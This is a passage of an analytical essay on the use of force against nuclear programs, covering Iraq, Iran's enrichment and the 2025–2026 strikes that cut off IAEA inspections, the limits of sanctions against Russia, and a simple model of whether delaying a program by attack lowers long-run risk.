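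Iraq's defeat in 1991 and the inspections that followed did much more to end its nuclear program than the strike did. In an essay, Braut-Hegghammer asks how to use the time gained by an attack, and suggests further strikes, containment or regime change. She considers Iraq a discouraging example of all three. Her judgment that containment "crumbled" seems too harsh with regard to nuclear weapons, because neither inspectors nor invading forces found a revived nuclear program in 2003.

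### Iran before the attacks

Iran joined the NPT in 1970. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions. In 2009 Western leaders revealed another secret enrichment site, built into a mountain at Fordow. American and European measures later cut Iran's oil exports by about half.

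In 2015 Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent for 15 years and to admit inspectors to more places, and in return other countries lifted many sanctions. The United States also accepted that Iran could keep some enrichment, so pressure alone did not produce the agreement. In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year, and in 2021 it stopped allowing the wider inspections and started enriching to 60 percent, closer to the level of about 90 percent typically used in bombs.

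By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. It contained roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times what the IAEA calls a significant quantity. Inspectors were still visiting Iranian facilities almost every day. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon, although no other country without nuclear weapons had enriched so much uranium to that level.

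On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations by failing for years to explain undeclared nuclear material. Iran announced the same day that it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day (Weiss 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*), and the inspectors still have not seen it.

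### The attacks and what inspectors can verify now

Israel bombed Iran for 12 days, and on 22 June the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, although the IAEA insisted that a safeguards agreement cannot be suspended, according to an agency report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, according to the IAEA (2025). But the agency's board then passed a resolution demanding more information, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void.

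On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the first strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but the conflict continued. In May, a drone damaged electrical equipment at a nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, and the plant then needed backup generators (IAEA, 2026). In June, Iran responded to another round of American strikes by firing on Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan (AP, *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states*, 2026).

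The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 sets out how little the agency can now verify:

| Item | What inspectors know |
|---|---|
| 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent | Not its location or condition |
| 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium | Not its location |
| Enrichment plant at Isfahan | Not its exact location; never inspected |
| Bombed sites | No access; satellites show no sign of rebuilding |
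| Bushehr power plant | Inspectors visited in September and October 2026 |

The IAEA "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", as quoted in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. This does not mean the agency has evidence of a bomb program. Satellites have recorded vehicles near tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored its most enriched uranium, but they cannot show what the vehicles carried. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that satellite monitoring could not replace access on the ground, according to dpa-AFX's *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

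Iran argues that it need not admit inspectors while the United States threatens to attack it, and that the inspectors' findings could help its enemies choose targets. Grossi replies that war does not cancel Iran's duties under the NPT, which Iran has not left. Iran's fear is understandable because attacks followed IAEA findings in 2025 and 2026, though this does not show that the agency helped to plan them. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the country had built underground sites because of American and Israeli threats, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). This does not explain why Iran hid some of those sites from inspectors.

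In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Russia had opposed a weaker resolution the year before and could veto any new sanctions.

The strikes did great damage, and the absence of rebuilding suggests that they set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium. They also ended almost daily inspections, and the location of enough uranium for about ten bombs is now a matter of guesswork. The attacks may have delayed a bomb by years if the uranium lies under rubble and Iran has no hidden enrichment plant, but they may have made a bomb more likely if Iran moved the uranium to such a plant.

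### Where compulsion is weakest

Countries have found no reliable way to compel a nuclear-armed state. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and cut many Russian banks off from the main international payment messaging system. Morse thinks these measures cost Russia more than ordinary sanctions would have, but they did not end the war, and China and India kept buying Russian oil. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not put the country on its grey or black list.

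A permanent member of the Security Council can also shield itself and its friends. Country P in the earlier thought experiment could veto sanctions over its suspicious laboratory and deter an attack with its nuclear weapons. The 2015 Iran deal included a way around the veto. If a participant complained that Iran was violating the deal, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto would bring the sanctions back instead of blocking them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, but Russia and China refused to recognize them. The permanent members would also be unlikely to accept such a clause for themselves.

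Threats can also increase demand for weapons. North Korea has survived with a bomb, while Iraq and Libya had none when foreign forces helped remove their leaders. A government that expects an attack may conclude that it should build a bomb first. *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* (2025) made this prediction about Iran. There is no public evidence so far that it has come true, but inspectors would have difficulty finding any.

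Biological programs would be even harder to stop by force than nuclear ones. A reactor takes years to replace, but a small team could rebuild a laboratory in months if its scientists survived and had kept samples elsewhere. Bombing the laboratory might also release pathogens.

### What delay is worth

Those who favor pressure can reply that it can be useful without fully succeeding. If it delays a program by ten years, the country's leaders may die, lose interest or accept a deal first. The cost of a program may also discourage other governments from starting one. Most countries have no nuclear weapons and could lose many powerful partners, so milder measures may be enough to make them comply.

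The value of delaying a weapons program by attacking it depends partly on whether the attack makes the target more determined. Suppose a government has a 5 percent chance each year of building a bomb. An attack would make this impossible for three years, but afterward the chance would be 10 percent a year. The attack would lower the risk over five years from 23 percent to 19 percent, but raise the risk over ten years from 40 percent to 52 percent. The two risks are equal after about six years, so with these invented numbers an attack helps only if something else removes the danger by then.

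Military force sometimes stops a state's weapons program. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it. Four years later Syria was in a civil war, and in 2014 Islamic State captured the area where the reactor had stood. If the reactor had still been there, the group might have seized its nuclear material as well as the laboratories it took in Mosul.
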